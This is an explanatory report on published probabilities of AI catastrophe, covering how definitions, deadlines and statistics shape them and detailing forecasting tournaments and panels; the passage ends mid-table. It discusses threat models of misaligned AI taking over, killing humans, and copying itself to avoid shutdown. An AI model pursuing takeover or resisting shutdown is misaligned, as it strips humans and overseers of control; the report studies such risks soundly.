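# Published Probabilities of AI Catastrophe: Where They Cluster, and Which Ones Model Uncertainty Would Change

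## What a published probability of AI catastrophe measures

Researchers, forecasters and public figures have published many estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a global disaster. They mostly have two dangers in mind: AI systems more capable than people could pursue goals that nobody intended and take control, or people could use AI to kill on a vast scale. The estimates cover nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gives 0%. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (a person with a documented record of accurate short-range forecasts) gave 0.38% for human extinction by 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the AI researchers surveyed gave a median of 5% for extinction or something comparably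 bad. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given 99.9% and higher. People call such an estimate p(doom), a term that began as an inside joke in online rationalist circles in the late 2000s, according to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*.

Andreessen and Yampolskiy disagree however the outcome is defined, but the superforecasters and the AI researchers may disagree less than it seems, or not at all. The superforecasters' 0.38% is for extinction by 2100, while the researchers' 5% also covers a permanent loss of human control and has no deadline, so one person could give both estimates without contradiction. To compare two estimates, a reader needs to know which outcome each one covers, by what date, and on what assumptions.

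### Outcomes, and which contain which

Extinction is the narrowest outcome in common use, but it still needs a definition. The 2022 tournament defined it as a world population below 5,000. Another question in the tournament defined an AI catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, whether or not many people die. The survey of AI researchers had a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another question in that survey was about "extremely bad" long-run effects. It gave extinction as the only example, so respondents had to decide what else counted. The philosopher Toby Ord's 10% for the century to 2120 is for a broader outcome still, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

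Some of these outcomes include others, which limits how their probabilities can compare. Extinction by 2100 would have to include a catastrophe above the 10% threshold. Otherwise, at least 90% of people would survive each five-year period, and after fifteen periods at least about 21% of today's population would still be alive (0.9<sup>15</sup> ≈ 0.21), even if nobody had another child. So a person's probability for the 10% catastrophe must be at least as high as their probability for extinction by the same date. The tournament medians are consistent with this, at 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction among superforecasters, and 12% and 3% among AI experts. Extinction also implies disempowerment, because no humans would be left to control anything.

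No such order holds between the 10% catastrophe and disempowerment. A pandemic that someone engineers with AI could kill a fifth of humanity and leave the survivors in charge, and AI systems could take over without killing anyone. *Taboo P(doom)* similarly objects to combining extinction and disempowerment into one number, because their starting probabilities should be quite different and the measures that would prevent each plausibly differ too.

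One person's estimate can differ several-fold depending on the outcome being estimated. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2023) reported, Paul Christiano, who once led language-model alignment at OpenAI, put the chance of doom shortly after human-level AI at up to "50-50" and the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die at 10 to 20%. A breakdown he posted at about the same time explains the gap. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Takeover accounts for 22 of those 46 percentage points, and it kills most humans in only half of the takeover cases.

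A definition can also be too narrow to include what a forecaster fears. In a 2023 study of sceptical and worried forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that this would cover only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI. He thinks a takeover would normally come with a booming economy, and that the AI systems in charge would keep some humans alive.

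Other definitions of catastrophe set a much lower bar than the tournament's. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes within five years. Under the definition in *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, an outcome is catastrophic if it causes a financial loss of more than $100 billion or a million deaths, which is roughly one eight-hundredth of the tournament's 10% threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel survey from mid-2026, shows how much the probability depends on the definition when the experts and the deadline stay the same. The median expert gave 62% for an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe at the 10% threshold by 2050, the median was 1% if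 AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

Surveys can produce a higher probability for one cause of an AI catastrophe than for the same catastrophe from any AI cause. One group of AI researchers gave the probability that future AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Another group gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause it, so these answers should have been no higher, yet the median was 10% and the mean was 19.4%. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. A twofold difference between two surveys may come from wording alone.

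### Deadlines and conditions

The probability that a catastrophe happens by a given date can only stay the same or grow as the date gets later. The superforecasters' median for extinction rises from 0.0001% by 2030 to 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The deadline made little difference to AI researchers' estimates. Their mean was 14.4% with a limit of 100 years and 16.2% with no limit, and their median was 5% both times. Either most respondents place nearly all of the risk within 100 years, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

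The study of sceptics and worried forecasters has the largest shift of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the 22 participants spent eight weeks on each other's arguments and barely converged. The sceptics ended with a median of 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100 and the worried group with 20%, a ratio of more than 160. The organisers then asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including large falls in population and very low well-being. The medians rose to 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. Because the outcome and the deadline changed together, their effects can't be separated, but the later deadline surely accounts for some of the increase. The sceptics' median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the worried group's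 was 2045.

A conditional estimate is a probability given that something else happens first. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave 2% for an AI catastrophe at the 10% threshold by 2100 if progress is slow, so that AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and 10% if AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Neither is a forecast of what will happen. To get one, a person has to weight each number by the chance of its condition. If these were the only two possibilities, and a forecaster who held both numbers thought rapid progress 30% likely, the unconditional estimate would be

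0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%.

A headline that quotes the 10% alone more than doubles this person's actual estimate.

The conditions attached to a published probability are often easy to miss. AI researchers answered the "extremely bad" question on the assumption that machines would at some point reach human level at every task, so their answers leave out the chance that this never happens. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which reused the AI researchers' question about extinction or disempowerment but added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. The audience's mean before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. The added word is one possible explanation for the gap. Others are that the audience had chosen to attend and that AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

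The probability of catastrophe also depends on what people do to prevent it. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* complains that the usual number leaves this out, as if the risk were fixed and regulation couldn't lower it. Christiano put the probability of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, given the efforts he expects people to make to prevent it, and at something like 50% if nobody makes any effort.

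### One set of beliefs, published as 35% or as 9%

In 2026 Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, commented under a survey of AI safety leaders that an AI takeover within ten years was about 35% likely. On what would follow, Shlegeris mostly agreed with Greenblatt, who in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts extinction at around 25% if misaligned AI systems (ones that go badly against their developers' intentions) seize effectively all power. Multiplying the two gives

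0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09.

A newspaper could therefore accurately report the same beliefs as "35%" or "9%", though Shlegeris published only the 35%. That figure is for takeover, so comparing it with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction would overstate the disagreement by a factor of four.

The 9% also has a different deadline. Greenblatt counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years, so 9% is the chance that a takeover will happen in the next ten years and cause extinction by the 2330s. The chance that a takeover causes extinction within those ten years is at most 9%, and presumably lower.

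### Medians, means and log-odds

Most figures from groups are medians or means, and on this subject the two can be far apart. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, the median is the middle answer, 5%, and the mean is the sum divided by five, 16.2%. Answers from 1,321 AI researchers had the same median and mean. If the highest of the five answers were 99% instead of 60%, the mean would rise to 24% and the median would stay at 5%. A few high answers can therefore raise the mean a lot, while the median doesn't show whether the answers above it are 6% or 90%. Comparing one group's median with another's mean is of very little use.

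Percentages have a further drawback when the numbers are this spread out. On an ordinary chart, 0.0001% and 0.38% would sit on top of each other, though one is 3,800 times the other. Log-odds avoid this. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = log<sub>10</sub>(p / (1 − p)).

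| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1 to 999,999 | −6.0 |
| 0.38% | 1 to 262 | −2.4 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −1.3 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | +1.3 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | +3.0 |

The scale is symmetrical, so 5% and 95% are equally far from an even chance. It also turns updating on evidence into addition. In an example from *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, a person starts at 0.01% and then sees evidence that is 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This multiplies the odds by 100, which adds 2 on the log scale and moves the person from −4 to −2, or about 1%. Probabilities of exactly 0% and 100% are infinitely far out, and no finite amount of evidence could bring a person back from them. Andreessen's 0%, taken literally, therefore can't be plotted on the chart.

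### Arguments and overall judgements

Two people can give the same percentage for the same outcome by the same date and mean different things. An argument-based estimate, such as Greenblatt's 25%, follows from stated steps and holds only if those steps are sound. Greenblatt assumes that AI systems with total power and no reason to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. Greenblatt then guesses that some small motive to spare humans is 85% likely and would fail to save them about 20% of the time, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that such a motive exists and is enough. Allowing for stronger motives and for AI systems that do not want rapid expansion lowers the probability of extinction by this route to 15%. Most of the remaining 10 percentage points come from extinction during the takeover itself, or because the AI actively wants people dead.

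The result depends heavily on the inputs. One reader of the notes accepted the argument's basic structure but put the chance that AI would care even a little about humans at no more than 10 to 15%. Replacing 85% with 15% lowers the result from 70% to about 12%, which changes extinction from unlikely to very likely.

An overall judgement is a number that a person gives after weighing everything, including the chance of being wrong. Christiano described the 2023 figures as all-things-considered best guesses, with no calibrated model behind them, that could be 50% one day and 33% the next. Such a number is less precise than one calculated by multiplying a chain of probabilities, but it already includes an allowance for bad arguments. With an argument-based number, the reader still has to estimate how likely the argument is to fail and what the risk would be if it did. Surveys and tournaments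 generally ask for overall judgements, though a respondent could still report the output of a single argument.

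## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran online from June to October 2022, produced the first large set of overall judgements from people with a forecasting record. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, and the economist Ezra Karger had applied for funding in 2021. Ord had recently published a table of his own estimates of risks to humanity, but Tetlock and Karger could find no systematic attempt to put such questions to a large group.

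Karger described the tournament's design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other, and asked for another revision. In the fourth and final stage, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could update again. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, and at every stage they wrote down their reasons, which totalled more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash prizes.

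### Paying people to forecast 2100

Tournaments usually motivate people by paying for accuracy, and the organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 on the short-range questions. A bonus for being right about 2100 would motivate hardly anyone, and nobody could collect one for correctly predicting extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock 2022) recommended scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements when the real answer will come too late to reward accuracy.

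*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to do this. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, splits them into two separate groups, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast, with bigger prizes for closer predictions.

This alone may not make anyone think hard about the actual question. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Each can answer 0 without any thought, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They could win by all saying 0. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the group always does the modelling, and that everyone who does it arrives at the same number, they can be sure of matching only by doing it themselves.

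The general version is a small model. Each forecaster receives a private signal θ<sub>i</sub>, an unbiased but noisy estimate of the true value θ, and chooses a forecast f to maximise

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e).

Here f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize, and C(e) is the cost of effort e, which makes the signal more precise. The best choice of f is

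f = (α·E[θ | θ<sub>i</sub>] + π·E[f̄ | θ<sub>i</sub>]) / (α + π),

a weighted average of what the forecaster believes and what the forecaster expects others to answer. If all the signals are unbiased, θ<sub>i</sub> is the best available guess at both, so the forecaster does best by reporting it honestly. A larger prize also makes effort more worthwhile.

Karger and colleagues discuss four ways this can go wrong. Forecasters may be lazy, or may collude with a friend in the other group. They may leave out information that they think the others lack, although in a team of 50, where each member has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that nobody does is only 0.9<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.5%. Forecasters who think the others are biased will predict the biased answer instead of the true one. Karger and colleagues propose countering bias by recruiting people known to be well calibrated, but this is a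 weak remedy when the question is AI extinction, because nobody has a track record on anything like it.

The method did well in a test on questions about events less than a month away. In June 2021, 1,284 members of the public forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. One group could win $100 for accuracy, another could win it for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third had no incentive to be accurate. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third. On a secondary measure, which used the whole range of each person's forecast, the group paid for matching did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy.

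Participants gave their own forecast for each long-range question and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer. Only the predictions about others counted towards a prize. The published figures are mostly medians of participants' own forecasts, so Hadshar's description of them as incentivised is a little misleading.

### The forecasts

The table gives the medians for AI for each whole group and for the fifth of its members who best predicted other people's answers.

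| Outcome | Group | Number | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (10% threshold) | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Best-scoring superforecasters | 16 | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% |
| | Best-scoring experts | 5 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
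| | Best-scoring superforecasters | 16 | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| | Best-scoring experts | 5 | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

For extinction, the experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, 37 times by 2050 and 8 times by 2100. For catastrophe by 2100, it is less than 6 times. The groups disagree most about whether AI could kill everyone soon, and least about whether it could kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The written arguments fit this pattern. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. This is an argument against extinction, but it says little about whether AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Those who were more worried listed possible means, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might need to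 succeed only once.

Although the experts gave higher numbers for some risks, the two groups gave nearly the same probability of extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids, about 0.004%. For these causes, forecasters can start from historical rates.

Over four months of argument, the median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters and from 6% to 3% among AI experts. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither group had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since no result that could embarrass them was due soon.

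### Below the medians

The best-scoring participants mostly gave lower probabilities than their groups. The best-scoring superforecasters put extinction at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters, though their figure for catastrophe by 2100 was almost the same as the group's. The best-scoring AI experts put extinction at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts, but the 0.24% is the median of only five people.

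If people who are better at predicting others' answers are also better at predicting the distant future, the lower numbers deserve more weight. Hadshar questions this link because superforecasters outscored experts only by being better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. The two groups predicted experts' answers equally well. The 2025 analysis also found that the people most convinced of AI risk overestimated how worried others were, which would have lowered their scores even if they were right about AI.

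The forecasts behind the medians also varied enormously. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) calculated percentiles of the forecasts from all participants who answered the AI extinction question, including experts in other fields, and expressed them as a constant annual risk for the 78 years from 2023 to 2100. An annual risk of *a* gives a total risk of 1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>78</sup> over that period, so the 95th percentile of 0.593% a year is a total risk of about 37%.

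| Position among the 156 non-zero answers | Annual risk | Total by 2100 | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.28 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | 1 in 100 billion | −11.0 |
| 5th percentile | 1.21 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | about 1 in a million | −6.0 |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% | −2.0 |
| 95th percentile | 0.593% | 37% | −0.2 |
| Highest | 3.19% | 92% | +1.1 |

On a percentage scale, the outliers are the worried participants, some of whom are 36 points or more above the median, while no one can be more than one point below it. On the log-odds scale, the sceptics are further from the median, with the 5th percentile 4 units below it and the 95th only 1.8 units above.

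Another seven people, six of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero, which, like Andreessen's 0%, cannot be placed on the log-odds scale. Grilo left the zeros out of the percentiles and supposes that these forecasters meant an astronomically low number. That is probably right, but zero is an odd answer from people selected for their care with probabilities.

### If advanced AI arrives by 2070

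Part of the disagreement could be about whether very capable AI will exist this century. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. Among the 78 superforecasters who replied, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median for extinction by 2200 was 3%. Among the just over 20 AI experts who replied, the median for 2100 rose from 2% to 6%, and the median for 2200 was 7%.

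The superforecasters' estimate more than quadruples when they assume AGI will exist, but the experts' estimate is still six times as high, compared with about nine times without that assumption. Most of the disagreement in this subgroup is therefore about what AGI would do once it existed.

The superforecasters' answers are hard to reconcile. Someone who put extinction at 0.225% overall, and at 1% given AGI by 2070, could not think AGI by 2070 more than 22.5% likely, because a 22.5% chance of AGI times a 1% chance of extinction already gives 0.225%. But when asked for the date of advanced AI, under a different definition, the superforecasters gave a median of 2060 (the experts' was 2046). The medians may not describe any one person's views, and participants may have thought the AGI definition was more demanding. Many may also not have compared their two answers.

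### One in 15 million

The organisers also put the questions to 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the median respondent gave 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' answers and the experts'. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, respondents saw the known probabilities of several unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI extinction fell to 1 in 30 million.

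Some of the drop may come from the examples. When the organisers removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability still on it. They may have had no number in mind and only wanted to express that extinction was very unlikely. The odds format may matter too, because people usually see percentages used for things like elections, and "1 in a million" used for lotteries. The survey changed the examples and the format at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

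Examples can improve an answer as well as distort it. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely someone in the United States is to die of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is around 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's answer of roughly 1 in 50,000.

It is unclear how far this applies to the tournament's participants. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee argued that the effect was probably smaller for them, since most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. The commenter who had raised the problem answered that a much smaller effect could still be huge. If the format moved superforecasters by a factor of a thousand instead of nearly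 a million, the effect would still be far larger than their disagreement with the experts. As of Karger's 2024 interview, nobody had repeated the experiment with either group.

Very small answers are best read as "extremely unlikely" rather than as exact figures. The superforecasters' 0.0001% for extinction by 2030 is one in a million, which is also a common way of saying "practically never". Two people with the same belief might write 0.1% and 0.00001%, a difference of four units in log-odds that would reflect only how they use small numbers. If an event doesn't happen, forecasts of 1% and one in a million look almost equally good, so the outcome can't settle which was right. According to Karger, most research on forecasting skill covers events with true probabilities between 20% and 80%.

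### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and both superforecasters and experts did far better than the educated public. Individually, they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but even it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

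On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
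| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were clearly closer, but the four results are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because language models improved faster than expected and that could account for all of them. The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts had expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

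The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero. The data therefore don't support giving either more or less weight to the extinction forecasts of those who best predicted AI progress.

The errors about AI progress give superforecasters a reason to expect advanced AI sooner. But by their own conditional answers, even certainty about AGI by 2070 would raise their median probability of extinction only to 1%. To reach the experts' numbers, they would also have to change their minds about what AGI would do, and benchmark scores provide very little evidence about whether AI systems would try to kill people or could succeed. More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability, and experts gave it 9%.

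### Complaints about the tournament, and the replies

Several participants were unimpressed by the discussion. One, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and feedback that often took more than a week to arrive. Others described teammates who hardly took part, or who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, told Rodriguez and Harris that some were excellent and some were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. He defends the tournament by arguing that earlier studies got even less effort from their experts, and that critics can always ask for more hours. In the institute's 2023 project, sceptics and worried forecasters spent more hours on AI alone, and the two sides still barely converged.

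Of the participants, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. Karger accepts that this makes it hard to measure how people changed their minds, but thinks it had little effect on the final medians because those who stayed mostly kept their first answers. This is less reassuring given that the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, their departure may explain some of that fall.

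The briefing material on AI may also have influenced the answers. It listed seven earlier estimates, including Ord's 10% and a 5% from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and four of the seven were exactly 5%. One critic suspected that the experts had been reluctant to stray far from that figure. A participant who put extinction from AI at 22% worried instead that people treated 10% as the highest respectable answer and stayed below it. Another participant replied that similar numbers would be unsurprising, since the tournament attracted much the same sort of people as earlier surveys. The superforecasters saw the same list and still ended at 0.38%, so it can't have influenced them strongly.

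The hardest criticism to answer is that the tournament's experts do not represent AI experts in general. Karger agrees, and calls the group a convenience sample. The organisers wrote to laboratories, companies and think tanks and asked their own contacts to spread the word. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged who counted as an expert. Of the experts who took part, 42% had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about human extinction from AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

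Karger also points out that selection may have worked the other way. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters declined to join because they thought the experts were wrong about the dangers and expected the questions to be dull. The superforecasters who did take part may therefore be more worried than superforecasters in general. Given these possibilities, Karger advises against assuming that the true risk lies between the two groups' estimates, since it could be higher or lower than both.

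## Later forecasting panels and AI forecasters

While the tournament was still running, another forecasting group, Samotsvety (2022), published a far higher number. Most of its members have strong records on public forecasting sites. The group asked its members for their "probability of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe", and their combined answer was 25%. APS-AI is Carlsmith's term for AI that has advanced capabilities, can plan, and understands its strategic situation. The 25% therefore assumes that no other catastrophe happens before such systems exist.

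The superforecasters' 0.38% was for extinction, while Samotsvety's 25% was for takeover. If a quarter of takeovers led to extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, Samotsvety's figure would imply about a 6% chance of extinction, still 16 times the superforecasters' estimate.

The two groups also answered more similar questions about what would happen if AGI, defined in practically the same way, arrived by 2070. The superforecasters gave 1% for extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. Samotsvety gave 38% for an existential catastrophe of any kind caused by AI. These are still different outcomes, but because both groups were assuming AGI by 2070, different views about when it will arrive can't explain the gap.

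Samotsvety's members disagreed a lot with each other. The eleven answers on takeover ran from 3% to 91.5%. To combine them, the team dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds of the other nine, which is the same as averaging their log-odds. For three answers of 5%, 25% and 60%, the calculation would be

(0.053 × 0.333 × 1.5)<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 0.297, or a probability of about 23%,

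compared with an ordinary mean of 30%.

Some members joined through social connections, which tilted the group towards effective altruism. The five who had not been highly engaged in that movement before joining gave 14% for takeover and 23% for catastrophe given AGI. Both figures are well below the full group's, but each is based on only three people's answers because the highest and lowest were dropped. Most members had also read or skimmed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and discussed it over several weekly meetings. This may have made them better informed than the superforecasters, or they may have given one detailed argument too much weight.

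### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied sceptics and worried forecasters to find out why people disagree so much. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. The eleven worried participants were all domain experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The more useful results are how far each side moved and what they disagreed about.

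Neither side moved much. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap between their medians in log-odds shrank from 2.5 to 2.3. Many participants said the project's arguments were not what had changed their minds.

As a check, the organisers also asked how likely it was that more than 60% of people would die. The median was 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the worried group, a ratio of 32, compared with more than 160 on the main question. The main question counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, which probably accounts for some of the sceptics' very low answers. Even so, many of the sceptics thought their own probabilities of existential catastrophe were worryingly high.

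Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first point, that human survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

The two sides also agreed that very capable AI is likely by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to get far beyond humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

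Participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that the answer to one of the top cruxes would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by 1.2 points.

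One reason the best questions had so little effect is that the two groups were looking for different evidence. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics looked for evidence of lethal technologies or of an AI system seeking power. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term effect on the economy or from most measures of AI capability.

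The groups also reasoned from different precedents. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The worried participants pointed out that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. The worried group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

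Readers of the results argued about that last difference. One suggested that it comes from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs an argument for it, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has ever happened. Another replied that most long arguments about the future still turn out to be wrong, and that one which fails to persuade people with good forecasting records probably isn't strong enough to be an exception. This is a fair reason for doubt, but those records are for short-range questions, and the superforecasters might be wrong to rely on historical precedent when the technology is new.

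### Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts, and its figures vary widely with the question. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, an analysis from around 2025, collected several of them. The median forecaster gave 33% for a fall of at least 10% in the human population within five years or less, from any cause, at some point this century. Another question asked whether AI would be the main cause if such a catastrophe happened, and its median was 40%. Together they give

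0.33 × 0.40 ≈ 13%

for an AI catastrophe at the 10% threshold, close to the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament.

The forecasters behind the 13% disagreed widely. The middle half of their answers ranged from 14% to 52% on the first question and from 15% to 75% on the second. Someone at the bottom of both ranges would put the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 2%, and someone at the top of both would put it at 39%.

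Metaculus forecasters gave only a 2% chance that AI would reduce the population below 5,000, the tournament's definition of extinction. But they also gave a 7% chance that humanity would be extinct five years after the first "general AI system". On another question, they put existential risk at 50% if such a system arrived between 2025 and 2030, falling to 8% if it arrived between 2060 and 2100. Different people answer each question, so no one forecaster necessarily holds all of these views. Samotsvety gives Metaculus little weight on AI in its report because the site encourages quick forecasts on many questions. The group guesses that fewer than 20% of the people forecasting AI there had done at least as much work as reading Carlsmith's report.

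Prediction markets have a worse problem, because nobody can collect a winning bet on human extinction. Manifold, where people bet with play money, had two markets on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, one at 5% and the other at 13%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of AI safety who thinks extinction very likely, created the one at 13%. It cancels all bets before anyone can know the answer, so traders are betting on how the price will move. Manifold's markets for 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood at 12% or 13%. Taken literally, those prices and the one in Yudkowsky's market imply almost no additional risk after 2030, which hardly anyone believes.

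### Experts in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has a much larger and more varied group of experts than the 2022 tournament. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 panelists from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts every month. In the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about an AI catastrophe at the 10% threshold, first assuming that AI is still only an assistant in 2030 (slow progress) and then that it has caught up with the best humans (rapid progress).

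The experts' overall medians, without either assumption, appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe (10% threshold) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
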